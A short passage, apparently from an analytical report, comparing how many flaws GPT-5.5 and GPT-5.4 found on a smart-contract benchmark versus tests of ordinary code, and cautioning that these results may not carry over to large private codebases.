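The scores suggest that flaws are easier to find in smart contracts than in ordinary software. GPT-5.5 found about 65% of EVMbench's flaws by searching whole projects. In Yang and colleagues' test of ordinary code, it found 48% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, even though it was given the change that introduced each one. GPT-5.4 found 45% of those bugs, but only 11% of the bugs in Paina and colleagues' test, which used whole repositories. These comparisons are rough because the models ran at different effort settings and EVMbench includes only severe flaws. Yang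 and colleagues found that severe bugs in ordinary code were easier to detect than less severe ones.

Results on smart contracts probably overstate how much harm a typical missed bug does in other software, and understate how many bugs an agent would miss in a large system. A small change to a well-tested library may well be easier to review than a contract, but a private system with 100,000 files is almost certainly harder. Outsiders are also unlikely ever to learn what the private system's reviewer missed.
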